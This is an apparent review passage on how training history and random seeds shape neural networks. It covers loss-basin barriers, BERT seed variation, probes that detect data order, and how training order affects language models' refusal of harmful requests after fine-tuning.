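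At the end, Kwok and colleagues move in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's and measure the barrier, which is how far the training loss rises above a linear interpolation of the two endpoint losses. If the barrier is close to zero, they treat the copies as being in the same basin.

For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between two copies. Half a percent of the way through training, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about 10% as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions instead of the same function with its units shuffled. Warming up the step size more gradually, using larger batches,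 and using wider, shallower networks made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. No setting removed the sensitivity at the start.

These results alone don't count against the landscape view, because a tiny change at the start can decide where one run ends without changing how often runs end in each place. A slight change in a throw can likewise decide how a coin lands without changing the odds. How quickly the sensitivity disappears is a bigger problem for the idea that SGD samples from a posterior. A sampler gets the proportions right by moving between basins, but these networks seem to stay in one basin from early in training. If so, later noise cannot correct the proportions, and we can infer little from the final temperature about how the basin was chosen.

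Pre-training usually makes networks more stable. Image classifiers that had trained on one set of photographs tolerated much larger changes when they trained on another, and later checkpoints tolerated more. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, the most heavily pre-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pre-training also sometimes made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable on school mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the pre-training data, which would make them brittle, but they did not test this.

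### Variation between seeds and dependence on history

Seeds can change what a fine-tuned model learns even when they barely affect its ordinary test scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was between 83.6% and 84.8%. But it ranged from 0% to 66% on an off-distribution test where the models had to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

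A posterior also predicts this kind of variation, but it rules out a change in the proportions when only the history differs.

Suppose 30% of networks with one history learn a syntactic rule. If 30% of networks with another history also learn it, the results are consistent with a posterior, even if individual runs are unpredictable. If 60% learn it instead, history matters. Detecting a difference that large takes about 40 runs per history, at 5% significance and 80% power.

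Training history can also leave a systematic difference within a single network. Suppose the network sees one random half of the data before the other, but both halves play the same role in the final training phase. A posterior would not systematically favor either half, so if the trained network still shows which half came first, that is evidence that its history mattered.

### Evidence from large language models

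In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether the order of training leaves a trace in a model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight language model, on six datasets in sequence, for five passes each. The datasets contained questions and answers about famous people, with names replaced by random strings so the model could not recognise anyone from pre-training. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell whether a name came from the first dataset or the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names left out of its training data.

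The model then trained for 30 more passes on all six datasets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, against 50% for guessing, and most of the fall happened in the first few passes. With more natural names and more varied sentences, the accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. When the data were mixed from the start, the probe did no better than guessing.

This is some of the best evidence that training history has a lasting effect. The mixed data treat names from the first and last datasets alike, so a posterior gives no reason to expect the model to separate them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing pushes gradient descent to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task. The distinction may lie along nearly flat directions of the loss landscape, where a posterior would spread out but a training run tends to move little. However, thirty passes may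 still be too few to reach equilibrium, and the trace alone does not show that the model answers differently.

History can also affect how a language model responds to later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started six copies of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from the same partly trained checkpoint. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, then gave all six identical fine-tuning. After this, the copies' scores on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability differed by no more than about a point. After identical preference tuning, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on text about safety.

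That comparison changes the data as well as the history. A control experiment with three seeds fixes this by giving two copies the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. The copy that read the safety text last lost less refusal on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points lost | 12.7 points lost |
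| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Ordinary forgetting could explain much of this, since one copy had another 500 million tokens in which to forget the safety text. Unlike Mutlu's, the shared training that followed did not go back over both sources. A defender of the landscape view could also treat each checkpoint as the prior for fine-tuning, which would give the two copies different priors. But the copies' training as a whole would still not be equivalent to Bayesian updating, whose result does not depend on the order of the data.

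The effect was smaller after more pre-training. In the main comparison with web text, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, 3.0 points after 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds), and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A short final stretch may therefore matter little after a long pre-training run, at least if the stretch does not grow in proportion.

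Other studies find that order has little effect. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on question answering and summarising, in both orders and interleaved, and all the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. However, each stage trained its own separate set of added weights, so later training could not overwrite what the model had learned earlier.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Models trained in all four orders went through the same broad phases of learning but spent different amounts of time in each. Training stability differed less between orders in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source, so the study cannot separate the effects of difficulty and source.

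*PolyPythias* (2025) reports ten pre-training runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes. Performance, hidden activity and the course of training were largely stable between runs, with some exceptions. The runs provide a baseline for how much language models vary by chance on these measures, but they do not compare models trained on the same data after different histories.

### Measuring what training leaves behind

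*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a way to tell from the weights which of two updates came first. The formula for swapping two batches, from the test of different histories, predicts how the weights will differ between the two orders. Sweeney calculates this prediction from the starting model, trains one copy on source A and then B and another on B and then A, and checks whether the actual difference in weights points in the predicted direction or the opposite one. This identified which copy had which order in 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 50% for guessing.

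The effect on the outputs was concentrated in a few tokens. In one four-billion-parameter model, giving less weight to the ten tokens with the largest predicted effect closed a median of 32% of the gap in loss between the two orders. The test needs both copies and both candidate sources, and the 92% figure applies to a single small step on each source. The trace fades with further training, so the method cannot explain differences that last for thousands of updates.

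Training history can persist in several places besides the weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis classify these places by how long the history lasts there and whether an experimenter can reset them.

| Where history can persist | How long it typically lasts | How to control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum and Adam's running averages | Tens to hundreds of steps, or longer for slow averages | Reset them, or copy them to both runs |
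| Order of the data | One pass or more | Save the order and replay it |
| Running averages in batch normalisation, which rescales activity using batch statistics | Until later batches replace them | Recalculate them on the same data |
| Queues of stored examples | Queue length divided by batch size, in updates | Empty or copy the queue |
| The weights themselves | No fixed limit | Compare predictions, and look for low-loss paths between the solutions |

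They also recommend publishing checksums of the data order and of these stored values, so others can check what a run carried over from one phase to the next.

Mutlu's experiment controls for most of these. Momentum was reset in both networks before the shared phase, they then trained on identical batches, and the architecture has no batch normalisation or queue. The difference that remained after 50,000 updates must therefore have come from the weights at the start of that phase.
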